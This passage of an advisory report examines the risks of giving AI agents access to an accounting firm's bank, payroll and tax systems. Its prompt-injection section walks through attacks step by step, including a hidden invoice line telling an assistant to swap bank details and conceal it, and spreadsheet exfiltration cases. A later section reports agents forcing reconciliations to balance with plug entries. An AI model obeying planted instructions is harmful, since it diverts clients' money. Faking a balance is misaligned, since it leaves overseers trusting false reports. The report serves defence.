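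If Mill Lane Bakery were a British company and Corran's agent read its account through an information provider, the agent could not use that connection to pay the flour supplier. With a separate payment provider, the agent could propose the payment, but the owner would normally see the amount and the supplier on her phone before approving it, and she would still have to notice any mistake.

The UK also allows a limited form of what US banks fear. Its largest banks must support recurring payments between a customer's own accounts, within limits the customer sets in advance. A program can use these payments to sweep spare cash into savings, but not to pay anyone else.

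These protections apply to connections through regulated providers. If the bakery's owner gives Corran her online banking password, an agent that signs in with it can read the account and make payments in London just as it can in New York, unless the bank detects it or requires a further check.

### What a firm should do with client bank logins

Corran's agent needs no bank access for the bakery's September reconciliation as long as the feed works, because it reads the bank lines in the ledger. If a line is missing, a bookkeeper can download the statement and give the agent the file. The firm should keep clients' bank passwords and signed-in banking sessions off any computer that the agent controls.

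Staff who need to see the account can have their own login. At Wells Fargo, an owner can give a delegate a separate username and choose whether that person can view the account or make transactions. If an agent took over the browser of a bookkeeper with view-only access, the bank would refuse a transfer. The owner can also remove the bookkeeper's access without changing any other password.

A bookkeeper's view-only access can become payment access without anyone intending it. If the owner makes her an authorised signer so that she can sign a cheque, Wells Fargo may automatically let her make transactions online. Corran should therefore check her online permissions whenever a client changes its signers. It should also keep the agent away from her login, since many banks require people to sign in themselves, even with a login that can't make payments.

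A firm that lets agents use client logins may also lose access on the day a supplier's payment is due. If Chase blocks the agent, a person has to make the payment, and only the client may have the phone that receives the security code. An agent that keeps retrying, as Muse did in Singapore, might even lock the client out of her own account. The program that runs the agent should stop it after the first refusal.

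Larger clients often bank under a treasury management agreement, a contract covering services such as wire transfers and batch payments, usually with several named users. Most of the October reports concern consumers, and Bank of America's limit applies to consumer deposits, so they don't establish what a business may do. The National Law Review suggests that banks consider adding AI clauses to treasury agreements as well. Before giving an agent access to such an account, Corran should ask the bank in writing whether software may use a named user's login.

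A business client also has less protection than a consumer if something goes wrong. Regulation E, a federal rule, caps a consumer's loss at $50 if she reports a stolen password within two business days, but it doesn't cover business accounts. Under Wells Fargo's May terms, a business is bound by a transfer that passes the bank's security procedure, even if nobody authorised it. The procedure verifies that the request came from the customer's login, and the bank states that the procedure is not meant to detect errors. If an agent in the bakery's account entered the wrong account number for the flour supplier, the bank could follow its procedure and still send the money to a stranger.

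Treasury services often let a business authorize one user to prepare payments and another to release them. If the bank permits software to sign in, Corran could give the agent a user that can only prepare payments. If it doesn't, the agent can produce a list of bills for a bookkeeper to enter. Either way, a person, or two if the client requires it, should release the money using a login and a device that the agent can't reach.

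## Payroll and tax systems

An agent that can submit pay runs can pay people from a client's bank account without access to the client's online banking. Clients usually authorise their payroll provider to debit their account, so submitting the pay run also starts the payment. Tax software can also direct money, because a US return can name the bank account that receives a refund.

### From bank details to payday

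Suppose Corran runs the bakery's payroll on Gusto, a US payroll provider, and a baker called Ana opens a new bank account. According to Gusto's *Pay your team by direct deposit*, an administrator can open Ana's record and type in the new numbers. Gusto recommends that employees enter the numbers themselves to help prevent fraud, and it may ask them to confirm the old account first.

Gusto then sends a test deposit, which can take a few days, and may ask Ana to sign a form. The test deposit can show that the account exists and accepts money, but not that it belongs to Ana. For a contractor, the administrator must also tick a box confirming that she checked the details in person or by phone. An agent working in her browser can tick the box even if nobody has checked them.

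QuickBooks lets some employees edit their own bank details, although Intuit's *Understand employee direct deposit changes* describes the feature as having very limited availability. Intuit emails the employee and the employer after a change, and the employer can switch the feature off. The emails help only if a person reads them, and if Corran has an agent sorting its payroll inbox, it might file Ana's notice with the routine mail.

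In the pay run, somebody enters hours, bonuses and time off, the provider calculates taxes and deductions, and somebody submits the result. Gusto sends each payment to the bank account on file when the employer submits payroll. HiBob's *Bank Account Changes and Payroll Processing Deadlines* (2026), guidance from a maker of HR software, describes a similar cut-off, in which payroll locks at 3:30 p.m. Pacific time two business days before payday and the system starts building payment files from the account details it holds then. If an agent enters a wrong account number for Ana and a bookkeeper corrects it after the cut-off, the correction may come too late for that payday.

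In one example in Gusto's *Payroll Processing Timelines*, the employer runs payroll on Wednesday, Gusto debits the company's account the same day, and the wages arrive on Friday. On the slower schedule, wages from a Monday run arrive on Friday. A firm has two to four days to notice a mistake, or less if it uses the same-day or instant payment that Gusto offers some employers for late payrolls and for bonus or correction runs. An agent that tries to fix its own error with a correction run could send money faster than it did the first time.

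The wages travel over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for direct deposits and debits. Since 20 March 2026, Nacha, which sets the network's rules, has required employers to label wage payments "PAYROLL" so that receiving banks can spot new or multiple payroll payments into one account. The banks don't have to act on the label. Nacha also scheduled new fraud-monitoring duties for 2026, starting in March for large companies and banks and in June for the rest (*Summary of Upcoming Rule Changes*, 2024). Such monitoring might catch 30 people's wages going into one account, but it is less likely to catch a single wage going into a new account, since people do change banks.

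The table shows which steps an agent could take alone. The middle column assumes the AI application doesn't ask a person for approval.

| Step | Through Gusto's connector | Through an administrator's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Change an existing employee's bank account | No tool for it | Yes, though the test deposit or a form for the employee to sign may delay it |
| Add a new worker | Yes | Yes |
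| Change hours and earnings | Yes, for up to 100 employees per request | Yes |
| Submit the pay run | Yes, for customers who have the feature | Yes |
| Debit the client and pay the workers | Follows from submission | Follows from submission |

### What payroll connectors permit

Gusto's connector gives an AI application 72 tools. Gusto's documentation lists tools to record a worker's time, change an unprocessed payroll, and calculate and submit it. According to Gusto's help pages, only a limited set of customers can run payroll this way during an early access phase.

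None of the 72 tools changes an existing employee's bank account, so an agent can't divert someone's wages in the most direct way, but it can still cause a payment to the wrong person. Suppose Corran's agent receives a forged email about a new starter at the bakery. It can add the worker, set her pay and invite her to complete her own registration, where she would normally enter her bank details. If the agent then records her hours and submits the payroll, it has used each tool for its intended purpose, and Gusto pays someone who has never worked at the bakery.

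The user who authorises the connection chooses which companies it covers and which data the AI application can read or change. Because Gusto runs both the connector and the payroll system, it can refuse a request that goes beyond those choices. If Corran connected only the bakery and gave read-only permission, the agent could only read the bakery's payroll, unless it had other access to the payroll system.

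An administrator at Corran could select all 40 payroll clients in one connection to ChatGPT or Claude, which would be convenient but much less safe. The permissions she chooses apply to every client, so if the agent needs to enter hours for the bakery, it can do the same for the other 39. She then tells the assistant in words which company to work on, so keeping clients separate again depends on how the model reads a name. To remove a single company, she has to authorise the connection again or disconnect all 40 and start over.

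Connecting an agent to Gusto requires full administrator rights. In Xero, Corran could reduce an agent's access to bank details by having a junior bookkeeper authorise it, but Gusto doesn't allow this.

More than 42,000 companies have connected Gusto's connector, but Gusto's own pages differ on how much protection the user gets. In the listing, Gusto promises that every change comes back to the user for confirmation. In the technical documentation, it tells users not to switch on automatic tool use in their AI application, which suggests that the application asks for the confirmation and that the user can turn it off. Corran should therefore check this setting on every computer. The listing also promotes using payroll data alongside email and spreadsheets. The documentation gives safer advice, which is not to connect any other MCP server in the same session, because payroll data could end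 up in another service.

Other software can connect to Gusto through its API, where permissions are finer. Under the 2024 version of Gusto's *Scopes*, each type of record has separate read and write permissions, called scopes. Gusto assigns an app its scopes when reviewing the app's purpose, and rejects any request outside them. A time-tracking app that can write hours can't change bank details unless Gusto has also granted it the scope to write those.

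An app with the right scope can add a bank account for an employee in a single request. According to Gusto's *Create an employee bank account* (2024), adding an account changes how Gusto pays that employee. ADP, a larger payroll company, also documents a way for software to update an employee's direct deposit. Before Corran connects an agent built on either interface, it should ask the vendor whether the app has permission to change these details, because the payroll provider and the vendor agree on the scopes between themselves.

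Intuit gives outside developers much less payroll access. Its January 2026 list has only one payroll scope, which gives read-only access to pay types and works only for QuickBooks Payroll customers. The list has no scope for changing pay or submitting a pay run.

Intuit's own connectors offer more than that list. In July 2026, Intuit updated its connectors for Claude and ChatGPT to answer questions about who is on the payroll, what the company paid each person, and whether it is ready to run payroll. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* lists running payroll and changing pay as "coming next". Existing users got the July tools with no extra setup. If a bookkeeper at Corran had connected Claude in the spring to chase invoices, Claude could have looked up wages by August. Corran should find out whether the ability to run payroll will also be added with no extra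 setup.

On 31 August, Intuit announced a similar connector for Perplexity Computer, an AI agent from the search company Perplexity, according to PYMNTS's *Intuit and Perplexity Team on AI Integrations*. Intuit says the connector can retrieve employees' payslips and payroll information. The announcement mentions no other payroll functions, but the connector can also send payment links and set up recurring invoices. An agent that reads Ana's payslip and then writes to the bakery's customers could disclose her salary without changing any payroll record.

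### What payroll access is worth to criminals

In October 2025, Microsoft described how a criminal group it calls Storm-2657 took over staff accounts at US universities to steal salaries. People, not AI agents, carried out these thefts.

The group sent emails about illness on campus or staff misconduct, with links to fake sign-in pages that captured passwords and security codes. Some accounts had no multi-factor authentication. Once inside a mailbox, the criminals created a rule that deleted warning emails from Workday, the HR system. They then changed the employee's bank details in Workday so that future salary payments went to their own accounts. In some cases they also registered their own phones to receive the victim's security codes.

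From March 2025, Microsoft saw 11 compromised accounts at three universities, which the group used to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. Microsoft doesn't say how many salaries the group diverted or how much money was lost. The thefts didn't depend on any flaw in Workday, and Microsoft warns that the same technique would work against any payroll provider.

Each stolen login gave the criminals one employee's pay, but an administrator's login at Corran controls the pay of 400 people if its 40 payroll clients employ ten each. The criminals needed one kind of access to change the bank details and another to hide the warning. An agent that handles payroll and email has both, and it could hide a warning by mistake while tidying the inbox.

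### The credentials of a US tax firm

A single payroll login is often enough to carry out every payroll task. A US tax firm holds several identifiers and authorisations from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), each permitting something different.

| Credential | What it is | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN) | A number that each paid preparer must put on the returns she prepares | No client records by itself, but a thief can put it on false returns |
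| Electronic Filing Identification Number (EFIN) | A number that the IRS gives a firm it has approved to file electronically | With tax software, the ability to send returns in the firm's name |
| CAF number | A representative's number in the Centralized Authorization File, the IRS register of who may act for whom | Nothing alone, but it links her to the clients who have authorised her |
| Tax Pro Account and related IRS services | Online accounts that a professional opens after proving her identity | Requests for new authorisations, and the tax records of clients who have granted them |

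A firm can limit an agent's access to IRS records through the type of authority it gets from the client. A power of attorney, on Form 2848, lets the representative see the client's tax records and represent the client before the IRS. A tax information authorisation, on Form 8821, only lets the firm see the records. Both forms name the taxes and years they cover. If a firm needs three years of a client's tax records but will never represent the client before the IRS, Form 8821 is enough. The IRS then enforces that limit on everyone who uses the firm's access, including an agent.

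The EFIN isn't tied to a list of clients, so anyone who can use it in the firm's tax software can send a return for any taxpayer whose details they have. The IRS lets firms check how many returns it has received under their number, so Corran could compare that count with its own records each week during the filing season.

Tax accounts are themselves valuable to thieves. Canada's privacy commissioner found more than 42,000 breaches of taxpayers' accounts between 2020 and 2023, in which intruders altered account details, redirected benefits and filed false claims (Mondaq's *42,000 Hacked Accounts Since 2020* summarises the findings). Taxpayers discovered many of these breaches themselves. The intruders attacked individual accounts, not accounting firms, but a firm's files hold many people's details in one place.

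Criminals target the firms as well. In November 2026 KPMG Canada confirmed that someone had accessed some clients' tax documents without authorisation, according to Global News' *KPMG Canada says client documents accessed in cybersecurity breach*. The firm didn't disclose how many clients the breach affected or how the intruder got in, and the article doesn't mention an AI agent.

### Where the taxpayer signs

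The bakery owner has to sign her personal return before Corran can file it electronically. In the usual procedure, Corran gives her a copy of the finished return and Form 8879, an authorisation that lists the main totals, such as her income, tax and refund. Once she has signed and returned the form, Corran enters a five-digit PIN as her signature, adds its own, and transmits the return. Companies sign a similar form. A power of attorney normally lets the firm sign a return for the client only in limited cases, such as illness.

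The law requires this signature, but Corran keeps the signed form and gives it to the IRS only on request. The IRS sees the PIN on the return but not the form, so it can't tell whether the owner signed or an agent typed the five digits without a signature. Some tax programs can hold a return until somebody records the signed form. Corran should use that setting if its tax program has it, and an agent shouldn't have permission to mark the form as received.

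Form 8879 also doesn't show the refund's account number, which appears on the return itself. If the agent changed the account after the owner signed, every total on her form would still match the return. The IRS would then send the refund to the wrong account, much as an employer does when a salary is diverted. Just before filing, a preparer should therefore compare the bank details on the return with those on the copy the client approved.

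An individual taxpayer can get an Identity Protection PIN, a six-digit number that changes every year, and the IRS rejects any electronic return filed under her Social Security number without it. If the bakery's owner withholds the number until she has approved her return, an agent in Corran's tax software can't e-file it before then. Many firms collect the number with the client's other papers in January, which removes most of this protection.

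Payroll tax returns are often different, because an employer can authorise a payroll provider in advance to sign and file them. Nobody at the bakery then signs each one. If an agent enters the wrong hours in September and nobody notices, the error may affect a tax return as well as Ana's wages.

In the UK, firms deal with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) through an agent services account, where "agent" means a tax adviser. Clients authorise the firm for particular taxes. The firm must get the client's approval before it submits a return and keeps the evidence itself, much as in the US. HMRC also lets approved software file VAT returns, using OAuth with separate read and write permissions. Once a firm has authorised a program, the program can generally act for every client who has authorised the firm for VAT, and a field in each request identifies the client. An AI agent that controls this field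 can switch between clients, as it could by controlling the organisation header in Xero.

### Why agents end up in the browser

A small firm can connect software to QuickBooks or Xero with a few clicks, but often can't do the same with US tax systems. The IRS offers APIs only to companies and firms it has approved. Each state has its own tax portal, often without an API that a small practice could use. Much professional tax software, especially older desktop software, has no public API. The quickest way for a firm to have an agent fetch tax records or fill in a return may therefore be to let it work in a signed-in browser or on the preparer's desktop.

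The best way to confine an agent is to give it its own account with limited access. Corran can do this in the ledger by creating a separate user for the agent and assigning it only the bakery. It can't do this on an IRS site, because a person has to prove her identity to get an account. The agent must instead use a named professional's session, which gives it all of her authorisations.

Suppose a partner at Corran has authorisations from 90 clients. She signs in and asks an agent to download the bakery owner's tax records, but the agent enters the dentist's taxpayer number from its notes by mistake. The IRS returns the dentist's records because he has authorised the partner too. If the agent copies a figure from them into a letter to the bakery owner, Corran has disclosed one client's tax information to another. US law restricts the disclosure of tax information more tightly than that of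 ordinary business data. The IRS's records show only that the partner looked up one of her own clients. The same session could also let the agent request or withdraw authorisations, although the partner asked only for a download.

A staff member can avoid all this by downloading the bakery owner's records herself and putting them in a folder that holds only that client's files. The downloads take time with 150 clients, but they give the agent the documents it needs without an IRS session.

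Tax software gives the firm more control, since professional programs generally let an administrator create users and limit what they can do. Thomson Reuters, which sells tax software, recommends in *A data security checklist for tax firms using AI* that firms restrict an agent to particular clients, tax years and types of document, and prevent it from filing returns or paying the IRS without a person's approval. The advice is sound, but the checklist puts the block on filing in the agent's own configuration. If that configuration is only an instruction not to file, the agent can still press "transmit".

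Corran could give the agent its own user account in the tax program, with access to the bakery owner's return but no right to file electronically. The preparer would review the draft, check the signed form and the refund account, and file the return under her own login on another computer. Before tax season starts, someone should sign in as the agent's user and try to send a test return. If the program can't separate permission to draft from permission to file, the agent should work outside it and produce a spreadsheet of figures for the preparer to enter.

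## Instructions hidden in client documents and messages

Corran can give an agent its own user account in the tax program and remove its right to file, but the agent still has to read what clients and their suppliers send. Some of those documents may contain text that someone wrote to steer the agent. This is called prompt injection, and it lets an outsider use the firm's access without stealing a password.

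### Why a model can obey an invoice

An ordinary program can keep its commands apart from its data. When a bookkeeper types a supplier's name into a form, a well-written program sends the name to the database separately from the command that stores it, so a name that looks like a command does no harm. Many early websites lacked this separation, and attackers exploited this by typing database commands into their forms. Programmers can now reliably prevent this attack, known as SQL injection.

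A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's rules, the bookkeeper's request and the text of the invoice as one sequence, and chooses its next step from all of it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, lists this mixture of instructions and outside observations among the basic reasons agents are hard to control. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to put the user's request above anything in a document. This training makes the model much less likely to follow instructions in the invoice, but nothing in the software enforces the priority, so the model can still follow instructions that are worded in an unfamiliar way.

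The developer also cannot make the model ignore the invoice, because the agent needs its amount, due date and supplier name. Zhou and Zhang write that a retrieved document can inform a decision without having the authority to approve anything. The flour supplier's invoice is evidence that the bakery owes £900, but it does not authorise a change to the supplier's record. The model has to infer that difference from the wording each time.

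### A change of bank details

Klerk.ru's *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, a post on a Russian accountancy site, describes a case that could easily happen at Corran. Someone emails an invoice that appears to come from the bakery's flour supplier. At the foot, in white type on a white background, a line asks the assistant to replace the supplier's bank details and not to mention it to the bookkeeper. If the agent obeys, the request passes through these systems:

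1. The mail filter looks for malicious code, finds only text, and delivers the message.
2. The agent opens the invoice to code it, which means choosing the ledger account it belongs to. The extracted text includes the white line, and the model calls the connector's tool for updating a supplier.
3. The connector confirms that the fields are complete and sends the request with the bakery's token.
4. The ledger confirms that the token is valid, belongs to the bakery's company and covers supplier records, and saves the new account number.
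5. On payment day a bookkeeper approves a normal amount to a familiar name, and the bank confirms that the instruction came from an authorised user.

Each system has worked correctly. Restricting the agent to one client doesn't help either, because the request concerns that client. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) classify prompt injection as a form of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who has none. They stress that a valid token does not show that anyone authorised the particular action.

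A few things could still stop the payment. Xero blocks a change to bank details if the person who authorised the connection lacks permission to make it. Some banks, including the large UK ones, compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn of a mismatch. A bookkeeper who phones the supplier about every new account number would also catch the fraud, if she learns that the number has changed.

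Telephoning also protects against an older fraud that needs no hidden text. If the forged invoice openly shows a new account number, even an agent that never follows instructions in documents may copy it as ordinary data, as a hurried bookkeeper might.

### Where outsiders can write

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read an inbox can receive hostile text through it. The same is true of most places where a firm's agent looks for information.

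| Source of text | Who can write in it | When Corran's agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, receipts and supplier statements | Any supplier, or anyone posing as one | Coding bills |
| Emails, attachments and calendar invitations | Anyone who has the address | Sorting the inbox, chasing documents |
| Uploads to the client portal | The client, or whoever sent the client the file | Preparing accounts and tax returns |
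| Bank transaction descriptions | Anyone who pays the client and adds a reference | Reconciling the bank account |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | Looking up a supplier or a tax rule |

A web page has much more room for an attack than a payment reference, which is short. A Klerk.ru article describes an August 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Brave, a browser company, hid commands in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise the page, Comet followed the commands, which could have given an attacker the user's one-time login code.

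Attackers can also put instructions in fields that few people think of as text. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French report from a security conference, a technical director at the security company Check Point described a business that used AI agents to read its security logs. Intruders wrote an instruction into a free-text field sent with every web request, and the agent stopped recording their activity. This is one vendor's account of an unnamed company, but any firm that lets an agent triage log files or form submissions has the same weakness.

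The channel also affects how often attacks succeed. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that delivers attacks through different channels, email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks in a group chat worked on every model, partly because of how the agent handled chat messages. If Corran's agent takes requests from bookkeepers in a chat that clients can also join, it may treat a message that a client writes or forwards as an instruction from the firm.

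Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents.

### Three conditions for data theft

To plant the false bank details, an attacker needs only an agent that reads text from outsiders and can change a supplier's record. Stealing data by prompt injection requires an agent that can read private data, reads text from outsiders, and has some way to send data out. An agent that answers the bakery's email and can look things up in the bakery's ledger meets all three conditions.

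Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but people often overlook a way for data to leave. Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and expense software, offered an AI assistant that edited spreadsheets. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes how researchers at PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security flaws, got the assistant to leak a confidential financial model. They imported a table of industry statistics containing an instruction in white text and asked the assistant to compare the table with the model. The assistant inserted a formula that fetched an image from the researchers' server and included the confidential figures in the web address. When the spreadsheet requested the image, it sent the figures to the server.

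Nobody had to approve the formula. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026, and Ramp fixed it on 16 March. The report describes a demonstration, not an actual theft from a customer.

PromptArmor had earlier found nearly the same flaw in Anthropic's Claude for Excel, which did ask for approval. The approval box didn't show the formula, so even a careful user could have approved the leak. Anthropic added a warning that displays the whole formula.

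PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a flaw in OpenAI's extension that let hidden text in one imported sheet run the researchers' script. The script copied the open workbook, found a link in it to another, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks from the user's account. The attack worked even with automatic edits switched off, and pressing "stop" didn't halt it. PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and had received only an automated reply when it published on 25 May. If a Corran bookkeeper kept clients' workbooks in one Google account, a supplier's spreadsheet sent to the bakery could have exposed the dental practice's workbooks.

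Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, has had such flaws more than once. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Copilot leak data when the user later asked it a question. Microsoft had already fixed it and said nobody had exploited it. In March 2026 Microsoft published another flaw. Hidden instructions in files or emails could manipulate Copilot's summaries, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026). GCVE's public record of that flaw, *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no known exploitation.

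SearchLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw reported in June, could expose emails and files after one click on a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so web filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw in August, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-written entry in its register of AI incidents. A fix closes one route, but the underlying model can still treat data as instructions.

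### How often attacks succeed

The best-known early test, AgentDojo (2024), put fixed hostile text into the results of an agent's tools and counted how often the agent obeyed it. According to a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), leading models had largely stopped falling for such fixed attacks by autumn 2025. A near-perfect score on them is therefore little evidence of a model's security today.

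Researchers then studied attackers that adapt. In autumn 2025 one group used a model to rewrite the hostile text after each failure. This broke twelve published defences, raising the attacks' success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. Others recruited human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

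Kurakin and colleagues built an even stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents work in eight teams, share notes on what has failed, and get up to 320 tries at each scenario. They try to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The action is harmless because the test is meant to measure whether the model follows the wrong instruction, and a model might refuse an obviously harmful action because of the harm alone.

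The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It lists their results alongside those from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting.

| Model | Tested by | Environment | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
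|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Graphical desktop, 14 scenarios | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | Simulated tools, 100 scenarios | 150 | 13% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | Simulated tools, 100 scenarios | 320 | 34% | Not tested |
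| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kurakin and colleagues | Simulated tools, 100 scenarios | 320 | 90% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3, an open model | Kurakin and colleagues | Simulated tools, 100 scenarios | 320 | 99% | Not tested |

The two sets of tests don't compare Claude with Gemini directly, since the attackers and tasks differ. Anthropic compared several companies' models on one set of 1,130 attacks, which it built with the security firm Gray Swan and others from a competition like the one above. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their makers offered them to the public.

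Weaker tests can still show high rates of compromise when nothing outside the model protects it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of undefended runs across many models.

All these figures probably overstate the risk from any one hostile email. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how a target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This offers Corran little reassurance, because an attacker could buy the same bookkeeping product and practise on it privately. None of the tests involved an accounting agent processing supplier invoices.

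### The arithmetic of repetition

A rate that looks negligible for one attempt can become serious over many. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 100, then 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Single attempts against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at that rate 100 attempts give the attacker about an 18% chance. Only hostile messages count towards n, so Corran's thousands of genuine invoices don't increase it.

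Readers can check the formula against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, and VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 on a graphical desktop without safeguards.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
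| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The formula overestimates each time because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. On the graphical desktop, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%.

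Attempts also aren't independent when the attacker learns from each one, and the formula can then give too low a figure. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded in about 13 more by attempt 320, but they succeeded in 21 more. The sample is small, but one would expect the success rate to rise when a group of agents share what they learn.

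For Corran, the most important dependence is between clients, because its agent runs the same model with the same instructions for each of them. Wording that works on the agent in the bakery's inbox will probably work in the dentist's, and an attacker could send it to all 150 clients. The likely result is either no loss or losses at many clients in the same week, which is harder for a small firm to absorb than an occasional theft. Anthropic makes a related point, that a single hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

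### Whether better models will solve this

Test results give reason for optimism. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in Anthropic's coding test and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

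Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The safeguards are also separate from the model. One program checks incoming text for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. A bookkeeping agent that another company builds on Opus 5 may have neither, so Corran can't assume that the test result applies to the product it buys.

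Newer or more expensive models aren't always more resistant. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5. In the public competition, a model's family and training also mattered more to its resistance than its general ability. A firm seldom chooses the model inside the software it buys, and the vendor may switch to a cheaper one.

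Attackers benefit from better models too. When Kurakin and colleagues used three Gemini Flash models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, none succeeded within 150 attempts. Argon, used as the attacker against itself, succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios. It was particularly good at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. A forged invoice could work the same way, since updating a supplier's bank details looks like part of paying the supplier.

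Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that a full solution may never come. The measurements fit that view. Better models will probably make successful attacks rarer, and a careful firm should prefer them, but the chance that a model resists an attack depends on the attacker, and that resistance does not limit what an agent is able to do.

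Corran should therefore ask a vendor which model reads its clients' documents, what safeguards surround it, and whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details. If a fixed rule outside the model blocks that change, the hidden line in the flour invoice can't redirect the payment, however it is worded.

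## Mistakes, overreach and leaked credentials

An agent can also do damage when none of the documents it reads are deceptive. Much of this damage comes from ordinary bookkeeping errors, which firms have always had.

### Three ordinary errors

In the first run of the bakery's reconciliation, the agent changed the dental practice's books by mistake. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice, doesn't catch this. If the agent enters the bakery's £900 flour bill in the dentist's ledger, it records a cost of £900 and a debt of £900, and both companies' books still balance. The firm finds the mistake when somebody notices the flour bill among the dentist's costs, or when the supplier chases the bakery for payment. An electricity bill would look normal in either ledger, so the firm might not find that mistake until the supplier chased the bakery.

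Agents can also repeat a batch. Suppose an agent is entering 80 supplier bills and the connection drops after the 60th. A careful bookkeeper would check the list of bills to see how far the batch got. An agent that starts again from the top enters the first 60 bills twice, and the bakery may pay some of them twice.

Many systems let software attach a unique reference to each request, and they ignore a second request with the same reference. This works well if a fixed program builds the reference from the supplier and the invoice number. If the model makes up a reference for each call, a duplicate bill may get a new one. Ramp, whose spreadsheet assistant leaked a financial model, has agent software that blocks any tool call identical to an earlier one. A duplicate could still get through if the model words the bill's description differently the second time.

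The third error is forcing accounts to match, which looks like success. Say the bakery's bank statement for September shows £318 less than its ledger. An agent asked to reconcile the two can make them match by posting £318 to bank charges. Accountants call such an entry a plug, and tired people make them too. But a reconciliation is meant to find out why the figures differ. A customer's cheque may have bounced, or someone may have taken the money. After the plug, the report shows a difference of zero, so nobody looks any further. An agent whose instructions define success as a zero difference can take this shortcut in all 150 ledgers.

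### Tests of agents on bookkeeping

The best-known test of AI accounting over several months is AccountingBench, which Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published in 2025. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, models closed the books of a real software company using one year of its financial data, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a human certified accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's.

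The errors then accumulated, and Penrose reported that the balances were more than 15% out by the end of the year. It also found models using unrelated transactions to fill the gap when a check failed, which is another form of the plug.

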